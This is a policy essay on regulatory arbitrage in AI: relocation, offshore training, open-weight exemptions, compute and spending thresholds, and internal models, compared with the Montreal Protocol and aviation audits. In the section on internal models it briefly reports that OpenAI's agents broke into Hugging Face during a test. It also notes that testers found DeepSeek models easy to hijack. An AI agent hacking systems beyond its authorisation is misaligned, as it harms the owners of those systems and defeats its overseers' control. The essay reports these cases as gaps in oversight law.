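Moving to Singapore did not end China's scrutiny of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters there from China in 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company. The next month China's commerce ministry said it would investigate whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology.

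Smaller countries have less power to keep a developer from leaving. France can block a foreign takeover of an AI company, but it cannot stop engineers from resigning and starting a new company in California. The United States and China are best able to prevent a departure, and their companies control most of the computing power.

### Training abroad without moving the company

A developer can keep its headquarters, staff and investors where they are and run only the training in another country. Moving the company changes different connecting factors than moving the training does.

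| Move | Where the parent is incorporated | Where training happens | Who supplies the computing | Where the customers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reincorporate abroad, leaving staff and chips in place | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Train in a foreign data centre rented from an American cloud company | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Train through a foreign subsidiary with its own data centre | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
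| Move the whole company | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |

Reincorporating abroad is cheap but achieves little, and governments already know how to deal with it. Since 2004, American tax law has generally continued to treat a company that reincorporates abroad as American if it does little business in its new country and its old shareholders still own at least 80 per cent of it. A licensing law could use a similar test.

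Training abroad is a better prospect for the developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence for training would cost a developer $4 billion over five years, mostly through delay, and that its home market is worth $50 billion. The formula for when moving pays then gives these results:

| Choice | a | p | Cost avoided, S(1 − a) | Cost of moving, R | Expected loss of market, pL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
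| Move the whole company | 0 | 0.50 | $4bn | $30bn | $25bn | −$51bn |
| Train abroad, when the rule covers training on home soil | 0 | 0.02 | $4bn | $1bn | $1bn | +$2bn |
| Train abroad, when the rule covers the company's training anywhere | 1 | 0.02 | $0 | $1bn | $1bn | −$2bn |

The company would lose $26 billion by moving entirely abroad, even if the government did nothing in response. Training abroad is worthwhile if the rule applies only within the home country, but not if it also covers foreign sites and subsidiaries. Countries sometimes write such rules. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran apply to foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control, although Canada and the EU have responded with laws forbidding their own companies to comply with the sanctions on Cuba.

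As the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, Chinese developers turned to foreign data centres and cloud services, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia. These cases are good evidence that a developer can train models outside the country where it has its headquarters. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer tried to escape its own government's licence, since China had little reason to punish companies for getting round an American restriction.

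In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have made offshore training much harder to hide from the United States. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, it required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with wide exceptions for 18 allies. American companies with a general authorisation to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing at home. They could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and those allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and it claimed authority over models trained anywhere on controlled chips, so a company using those chips in Malaysia would have remained under American export law. Gibson Dunn doubted that officials could enforce this on foreign developers, who might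 never have heard of the rule.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most of the duties would have applied, that it would withdraw the rule. The limits on how much computing American companies could hold abroad disappeared, along with the standing control on model weights. Under older controls, a company still needs a licence to send advanced chips to China, much of the Middle East and several dozen other countries, or to a Chinese-owned firm anywhere. It generally needs none for Germany or Japan.

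The controls largely do not cover cloud services, because a customer who rents a chip remotely does not export it. On the day it announced the withdrawal, the Commerce Department warned that a licence might be needed if a supplier knew its chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. Leicht observed in March 2026 that Chinese companies could still rent American chips remotely.

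American developers can build computing freely in allied countries, and elsewhere with permission. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the administration's support. Redwood Research expects that even a gradual shift abroad would provoke the government, while Leicht thinks it would not if the host countries presented it as investment in American firms. The expansions so far support Leicht's view, though none was an attempt to escape a rule. If Congress required a licence for training on American soil, a developer with a large site abroad would already have paid most of the cost of avoiding it.

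### Threats to leave and what companies did

Developers have often warned that regulation will drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. He was threatening to withdraw from the European market, not to move the company. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". It opened an office in Dublin and in 2025 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

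California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, so its effect on where AI companies locate was never tested. Before the veto, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not exempt a company, since the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

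The state passed SB 53 a year later. Anthropic had endorsed the bill and published a compliance framework before the law took effect in January 2026, and both it and OpenAI have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence of how companies would respond to strict licensing, because SB 53 mainly requires documents and would still apply if they moved to Texas. Instead of moving, some investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a campaign group in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

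Companies do sometimes move their headquarters. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX and X would leave California for Texas, citing a state law about gender identity in schools. SpaceX has since absorbed his AI company, xAI. But Musk has unusual control over his companies, and AI rules had nothing to do with his decision to move SpaceX and X.

Developers constrained by European rules have usually responded by delaying products, as GovAI's figures on releases show. No frontier developer has yet moved its headquarters to another country to escape an AI rule. That record probably understates the risk, though, because a company doesn't need to leave if its threat to do so succeeds. While Altman was talking about leaving Europe, OpenAI was also lobbying to soften the draft Act, and a legislature that gives way never finds out whether the company was bluffing. Also, no government has yet imposed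 the kind of rule that would make leaving most attractive.

### Whether looser rules would help

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives the broadest reply to industry warnings about "regulatory arbitrage". He rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race, and three promises behind it.

Abiri disputes three arguments for deregulation. The first is that moving faster gives a country a lasting lead. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country would be giving up permanent protection for a temporary advantage. The second is that lighter rules speed up innovation. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and cites research on environmental law, including a 2017 review by Antoine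 Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The third is that deregulation makes a country more secure. Abiri argues that it makes a country less secure, because there would be fewer checks on cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI.

A defender of the relocation argument could accept nearly all of this and still worry that companies will move. Abiri considers what is good for a country, but a company decides for itself and may gain by moving even if every country loses. His figures on the narrowing gap also suggest that delay hurts a company more. If a rival is three months behind, a licence that takes six months gives it enough time to catch up. And if dangerous capabilities spread within months, a licence in one country delays them only briefly unless other countries adopt something similar.

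The point about delay is the strongest of these, and the environmental studies do not refute it, because a factory can usually keep operating while it fits a filter. Drug approval is a better guide, because the American drug lag disappeared once reviews became faster, without looser standards. If a regulator decided on training runs within weeks, developers would have much less to gain from going abroad.

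## Avoiding AI rules without moving: exemptions, thresholds and limited release

A developer can sometimes avoid a rule without going abroad, because a model can fall outside the rule's definition of covered models through its type, its size or the way its developer releases it. In the formula for when moving is worthwhile, R is then close to zero. So is p, since a government has little reason to punish a company for using an exemption that the government wrote. Using most of these gaps is what Pollman calls categorical arbitrage, but the gaps can also determine which country's developers have the lighter burden.

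### Open models under the American framework

The framework that American officials finished in August 2026 lets developers submit closed models for review before release but leaves out open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the text states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Dahlkamp and colleagues had described an exemption for lower-cost open models only. The text is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how wide the exemption is.

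Critics think the exclusion helps Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. An American company that agrees to a review may wait up to 30 days before showing a model even to outside partners, while Moonshot or Alibaba can publish weights as soon as they are ready. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser and one of Yew's co-authors, said the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

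The size of the boost depends on how far behind they are. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, now trail the best closed ones by some months. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at about three months. If the lag is still three months, a 30-day wait before each American release uses up a third of the lead. But only developers that volunteer for the review have to wait, so the boost is probably modest.

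The framework leaves out open models mainly because it depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a source familiar with the discussions told Axios. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, described the framework as a way to cooperate before release and said officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. Chan suspected another motive, that the administration fears a few closed companies dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition.

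These are better reasons for exempting Moonshot than for exempting an American company that is about to publish the weights of a powerful model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, but a company cannot switch off a model once it has published the weights, so a review before release matters more for an open model. The exemption also gives a developer that expects a difficult review a reason to publish the weights instead. No developer is known to have done this, and a closed developer that did would lose much of its income from selling access.

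The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption, which spares open-weight models some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The United States could likewise apply its classified test for "covered frontier models" to both open and closed models. American open developers would then face a review that their Chinese rivals ignore, which would increase the advantage the critics complain about.

### Foreign weights after publication

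A rule on release has little effect on a foreign company that has already published a model's weights, since even the company can no longer recall them. A government that objects to the model can act only against the people who host or use it.

Hosting companies are easier to regulate. The largest open models need servers with several expensive chips, so most businesses pay a hosting company to run them, and that company has an address and a bank account in the country. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Since nobody can guarantee the security of a large model, such a rule might work as a ban on hosting. American firms, including those that only wanted to summarise documents, would then lose access to some cheap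 and capable models.

Officials also weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Listing would hurt a developer that needs American chips or software, but it would do less to restrict the use of weights already released, because downloading a public file supplies nothing to the developer.

Another option is supply chain restrictions, which would apply to the American side. The Commerce Department used such a power in 2024 to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That ban was effective partly because antivirus software is of little use without regular updates from its maker. A model, by contrast, keeps working without any contact with its developer.

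The mildest option was an official advisory against using Chinese models, which would mainly influence banks, hospitals and government contractors. Officials have also begun to complain more loudly about distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If they could show that a Chinese developer had copied an American model this way, they would have another reason to use any of these tools.

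None of these measures does much about a person who runs a smaller open model on a private computer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider what governments could do if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that strict limits on possessing and using such models might then seem necessary, but would put personal liberty at serious risk and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by giving its defenders the strongest models. This is expensive, but unlike a release rule, it works against a model from any country.

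### Why compute thresholds go out of date

The usual compute thresholds are 10^25 operations, which is ten trillion trillion, and 10^26, which is ten times as many.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or a data centre capable of 10^20 a second | The developer or owner reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
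| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The law presumes systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties | The developer publishes safety documents and reports incidents | In force |
| Federal bill drafted by Anthropic | 10^25 operations | The law treats the model as a frontier model | Circulating in Congress |

The thresholds started as rough markers for generations of models. According to Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, already exceeded the European threshold. Supporters of California's vetoed S.B. 1047 wanted its 10^26 threshold to cover the next generation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that nothing in the research literature shows that a model becomes dangerous at either threshold.

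Compute was still a sensible choice at the time. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as its developer adds data and computation. A developer could therefore estimate a model's ability before training it, and officials could tell who was building the strongest models by tracking chips and electricity. Caputo adds that a high threshold kept the burden on a few rich companies and off their customers.

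As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary companies train models above a fixed computation threshold, so the rule covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Better methods reduce the computation that strong models need, so some of those models fall below the threshold. For example, if the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is also below the European threshold of 10^25.

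OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed another problem. OpenAI had trained it, by rewarding correct answers, to reason at length before replying, and it did better when it had more computing power to answer with. The computing a model uses to answer does not count towards a training threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although it beat many leading models at coding.

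The clearest evidence that the American threshold of 10^26 operations is out of date came in early December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, posted on X about the company's training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many far fewer. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that McCandlish's count includes the later stages of training, so stricter counting would not put these models over the threshold.

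As a reply to backslashN observed, the word "most" means that the largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. If any did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law. But that law requires a public report only for each new frontier model, so a strong model below 10^26 could come out without one. Most of the models may still be above the European threshold. There is no sign that Anthropic kept them small to avoid regulation, and a company that pays for its own computing wants to use less of it anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless expect some developers to aim just below a threshold, which would require officials to audit training runs to detect it.

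Lowering the threshold has its own drawback. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to the 10^25 line in the federal bill that Anthropic drafted. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the line is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers and benefit richer rivals. In October he had warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). McCandlish's disclosure weakens the claim that the line is 100 times too low, because a model that used fewer than 10^26 operations is less than ten times above it. The warning about Silicon Valley may well come true as computing gets cheaper.

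From 2027, a California state department must report every year on whether to change the law's thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Endowment noted that DeepSeek's models of the time fell below the 10^26 threshold, although American government testers had found them much easier to hijack than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The legislature acknowledged in the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But an annual report followed by a new bill could easily take two years, and by then the hypothetical model above would need only a ninth of the computation.

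The European law can adjust faster because its threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on evidence of its abilities, but the AI Office has to notice the model first. That is easy when five well-known companies build everything important, and Caputo doubts that it will stay easy if cheaper methods let many more companies build important models.

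A law could instead apply once tests reveal a dangerous ability, but developers would then have a reason not to look for one. A law could also set its threshold using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the data but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code, so a legal threshold based on it would have the same problem with models like o1.

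### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating any company that spends more than a set amount on developing general-purpose AI, instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. Their sample text covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plan to do so in the current one. The duties could range from publishing safety information to undergoing inspections like those at a nuclear power plant.

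One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's two main reasons is that lawyers would have to settle many questions about how to count computation. They would have to decide, for example, whether to count a failed training run or the computing used to generate artificial training data. They would also have to decide whether a small model is covered if its developer trained it using a better design that a large model invented. Different states could give different answers, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

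The other reason is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, on a task that none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, in which a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for drug regulators to license each product.

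A company could try to avoid the rules by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic. Banking law, for instance, treats companies under common control as one. They add that with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, a sudden division into small companies would be easy to notice. They are probably right about American companies, but a state regulator would find it harder to add up the spending of a private Chinese group that publishes no accounts.

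Relabelling is a more serious problem than splitting because it needs no new companies. A developer could call some of its research product development or safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this difficulty in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define the work that makes AI more capable, so that governments or companies could limit the computing devoted to it. Counting everything an AI company does is the hardest definition to cheat. But under a limit, it would discourage safety research, so they exclude some safety research and accept a more complicated rule. The simple definition seems better for deciding which companies a law covers, since a company loses little by having its safety research counted towards the $1 billion threshold.

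A spending threshold also goes out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Some of that paid for serving customers, which would not count as research. A $1 billion threshold would probably have missed Anthropic in 2023. At the same fourfold annual growth, a smaller firm spending $65 million would reach just over $1 billion in two years. Legislators would have to raise the threshold regularly, though they can follow spending in the newspapers, which they can't do for training methods.

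The objection Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously is that their rule would miss dangerous models from small companies. They answer that the largest developers would still need special supervision, but admit that they have no good solution for the rest. McCandlish's disclosure strengthens the objection, because small companies also benefit when computing requirements fall.

California has combined the two approaches. Legislators added a $100 million revenue test to the compute threshold to spare start-ups, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and later raised the amount. The main duties therefore apply only to developers that meet both tests. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a leading model without meeting the revenue test, whereas a test based on spending would cover it. Ziosi writes that California still has to make choices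 about how to apply the law, including which companies to cover.

### Withholding a product from a region

A developer can also obey a destination rule by not selling where it applies. GovAI's count of late and missing releases suggests that this is a common response to European data protection law. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish data regulator raised questions and Google gave users more information and more control over their data. EU users waited four months for a product that complied better with their law, which is how a destination rule should work.

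Withholding a product from a country defeats the purpose of a rule there only if the product can still cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A chatbot that misuses its customers' data does no harm in a country where it has no customers. But someone in another country can use a model that helps criminals break into computers to attack a hospital in Lyon. The AI Act requires providers to assess dangers that include cyberattacks. A developer that stays out of Europe has complied with the Act, yet Europeans are exposed to the danger without having either the product or the safety tests.

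The EU could claim authority over any model whose misuse might harm people in the Union. It would have trouble enforcing that claim against a company that has already left its market, because exclusion from the market is its strongest sanction. A shipowner who changes flag on the way to the scrapyard is in a similar position. Other governments would also object to European rules for products that nobody sells in Europe.

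When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for the models that could interpret images excluded people and companies based in the EU. It still allowed Europeans to use products that other companies had built on those models. An American firm could therefore sell Europeans such a product while a French firm could not build one, so the licence restricted European competitors more than it protected European users.

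Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 partly close the gap. If a developer has clearly kept its model off the EU market, including inside other companies' products, then another firm that puts it on that market in its own product counts as the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. This firm did not train the model and cannot say what data went into it, so it will often give up the European sale. It is unclear how the guidelines would treat a licence like Meta's, which permitted such products.

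### Models that stay inside the company

Developers also use models that they have not released to anyone. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts of December 2026 include three such models, from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI's chart also shows an unreleased model from November.

A developer has to run a model to find out whether it is safe, and the AI Act exempts testing and development before release partly for that reason. The exemption makes less sense once the company uses the model for its everyday work. The Act's preamble tries to draw the line by treating a provider's own model as being on the market when the provider builds it into a product or service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product and do not affect people's rights. The exception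 plainly covers a model that sorts the company's expenses, but arguably not one that writes most of the code for the company's chatbot. No court has ruled on the point.

A rule triggered by a model's release does not protect outsiders from the risks of internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses an unreleased model to make money on the financial markets. A real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. The law does apply to developers before release, so the gap was probably in its definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or a very large loss. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked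 the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In November a panel advising California's governor recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, under standards that the state would set for all AI companies. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that officials would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. Companies could then not avoid the rules by staying below a size threshold or by using a model only internally. But a start-up that fine-tunes an existing model might have to pay for tests designed for companies like Anthropic, and the state would need many more qualified testers.

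Companies have offered a voluntary alternative. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to admit evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk staff, so they can check safety practices and report incidents. They would also track how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. This would show outsiders far more than release rules do, but only at companies that agree to it, and companies with something to hide are the least likely to agree.

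A compulsory rule on internal use would have to be an origin rule, because an unreleased model has no customers. As with a rule on training, a developer could avoid it by using a foreign data centre, unless the law also covered the company's operations abroad.

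## International agreements that limited arbitrage

A country that extends its rule to a company's foreign operations can enforce it only if the company still wants something from that country. Governments have faced this problem with ozone-destroying chemicals, unsafe airlines, money laundering and corporate tax. In each case they agreed on a common standard and penalized staying outside it. The agreements have reduced opportunities for arbitrage, though the evidence is much stronger for some agreements than for others, and none has eliminated them.

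### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam when scientists discovered that they damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A tonne of CFC does the same damage wherever it escapes. If only some countries had banned CFCs, factories could have moved to the others, and the bans would have done little to protect the ozone layer.

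The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits both a country's production and its consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (OECD, 1997) explains that consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The original treaty required members to halve the main CFCs by 1998. Governments later agreed to phase them out by the end of 1995 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Governments could move quickly because a new timetable for a chemical already in the treaty binds every member after six months, without ratification.

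Members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that joined but rejected a later amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals in that amendment, so it cannot gain by signing selectively. A non-member that obeys all the limits and reports its data may trade as if it had joined.

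The OECD review describes the accounting rules as a way of encouraging exporters to persuade their customers' governments to join the agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country makes 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and sells 20,000 to a non-member. Until 1993 its consumption counted as 80,000 tonnes. From 1993 it could no longer subtract those exports, so its consumption counted as 100,000 tonnes and might have exceeded its limit.

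The trade bans put more pressure on non-members as membership grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country earns $40 million a year from exporting refrigerators and would save $10 million by continuing to use CFCs. If members buy a share *m* of those refrigerators, staying out costs the country $40 million × *m*. It gains by staying out only while *m* is below a quarter, and every country that joins raises *m* for those still outside. The treaty could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so *m* was likely to be large from the start.

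A poor country that exports no refrigerators has little to fear from such a ban. The treaty therefore gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their switching costs. China and India had refused to join without financial help. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

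A CFC maker could have exploited the extra ten years by building a factory in a country with the later deadline. To discourage this, the treaty let developed countries produce 15 per cent above their limits to supply developing ones. This did not prevent smuggling. After 1995, CFCs were cheap and legal in some countries and scarce in others, and smugglers brought them into the United States, often labelled as recycled.

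Every country has now joined the treaty, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Duncan Brack, a British policy researcher who studied the trade rules in the 1990s, concluded that they helped significantly to attract members. But the treaty also benefited from luck. DuPont, the largest American CFC producer, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be available in volume within five years, and they turned out to be cheaper than the industry had predicted. S was therefore small in the formula for when moving pays. Nobody knows how well the trade bans would have worked if giving up CFCs had been very expensive.

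Members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided against it. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether a factory used them to clean a circuit board. A government that wanted to ban the products of unlicensed training runs would have similar trouble identifying them.

### Hidden production of CFC-11

CFC-11, used mostly to blow insulating foam, was one of the main chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production. In May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2013 as before, which meant that someone was making it again.

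Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They took measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which polluted air from China sometimes reaches, and used weather models to work out where each plume had come from. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the scientists' own account, says the increase came primarily from Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces.

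NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the measurements before, during and after the breach, in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Emissions had not reached zero before the breach because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the worldwide fall by 2019, give or take 30 points. Scientists could not locate the rest because there are too few measuring stations.

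*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought foam chemicals online in China in 2018, tested them and found CFC-11. The agency suggested that tighter building standards and limits on the usual substitute had raised the substitute's price, leading small foam makers to return secretly to the banned chemical, which was evasion rather than arbitrage.

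China's delegation at first called the group's report "baseless accusations". Within months, officials had inspected 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten companies and 29.9 tonnes of it at two production sites, less than 0.5% of one year's extra emissions from eastern China. The inspectors either missed most of the production or arrived after it had stopped. At a meeting of members in November 2018, China admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak".

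Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions of two chemicals that factories use or produce when they make CFC-11 declined one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Production may therefore have begun to fall in 2017, before the breach became public. This fits a little awkwardly with the usual account, that exposure forced China to act and emissions then fell, though inspections probably did much to end the production. In either case the breach was short, and Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, present evidence that the phase-out of another major CFC held.

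The measurements worked because the evidence was in the air over South Korea and Japan, outside Chinese officials' control. Other parts of the world are less well monitored. At their November 2026 meeting, members discussed new stations, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them or on new measures against illegal trade. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) counted only 29 national licensing systems that issue a licence for each shipment.

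The treaty's largest leak is now legal, because its limits exclude feedstocks, the controlled chemicals that a factory uses up in making something else. Experts advising the members estimated in the 1990s that only about 0.5 per cent of a feedstock would escape. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical figure at 3.6 per cent and reports that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If this continues, the paper projects that the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover around 2073 instead of 2066. The exemption was reasonable when negotiators wrote it, but the industry then changed, as also happened with the compute thresholds in AI laws.

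### Aviation safety audits

An airline flies under a certificate from its own country's aviation authority. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, other countries must recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that the authority issues if its requirements meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. An airline could therefore gain from choosing a lax authority, as a shipowner can gain from registering a ship in a lax country.

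Aviation has fewer flags of convenience than shipping, partly because of how countries grant routes. Two governments usually agree on which airlines may fly between them, and each can normally refuse an airline that the other country's nationals do not own and control. This ownership rule resembles the "genuine link" requirement that failed in shipping, but it works better because each government decides who lands at its own airports and needs no worldwide agreement on what the link means.

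The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited all its members since 1999. The auditors examine a country's aviation laws and how it trains inspectors, licenses airlines, and investigates accidents. ICAO publishes the results but cannot close any airspace itself, and the United States and the European Union impose the sanctions.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating other countries' aviation authorities in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* describes two ratings. Category 1 means that the authority oversees its country's airlines according to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and Category 2 means that it does not, for example because it lacks the necessary laws. The FAA says that it rates the authority rather than any airline,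 and that it applies ICAO's standards rather than its own.

The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* describes the effects of a downgrade. When the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, and Mexican aircraft faced more scrutiny. Mexico did not regain Category 1 until September 2023, so American airlines could add routes between the two countries while travel recovered from the pandemic, but Mexican airlines could not.

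When the FAA downgrades a country's safety rating, well-run airlines there suffer along with badly run ones. This is unfair to the well-run airlines but gives them a reason to press their government for a better regulator. After the FAA downgraded India to Category 2 in January 2014, Centre for Aviation's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India's aviation safety oversight* predicted that Jet Airways, a private carrier, would suffer most. India was then one of 16 countries in Category 2, out of 88 that the FAA had assessed. It regained Category 1 in April 2015.

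The American safety rating puts no pressure on a country whose airlines do not want to fly to the United States. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) announced that the agency would drop such countries from its list because it had little contact with them. Similarly, a ship that never calls at a strict port avoids inspection there.

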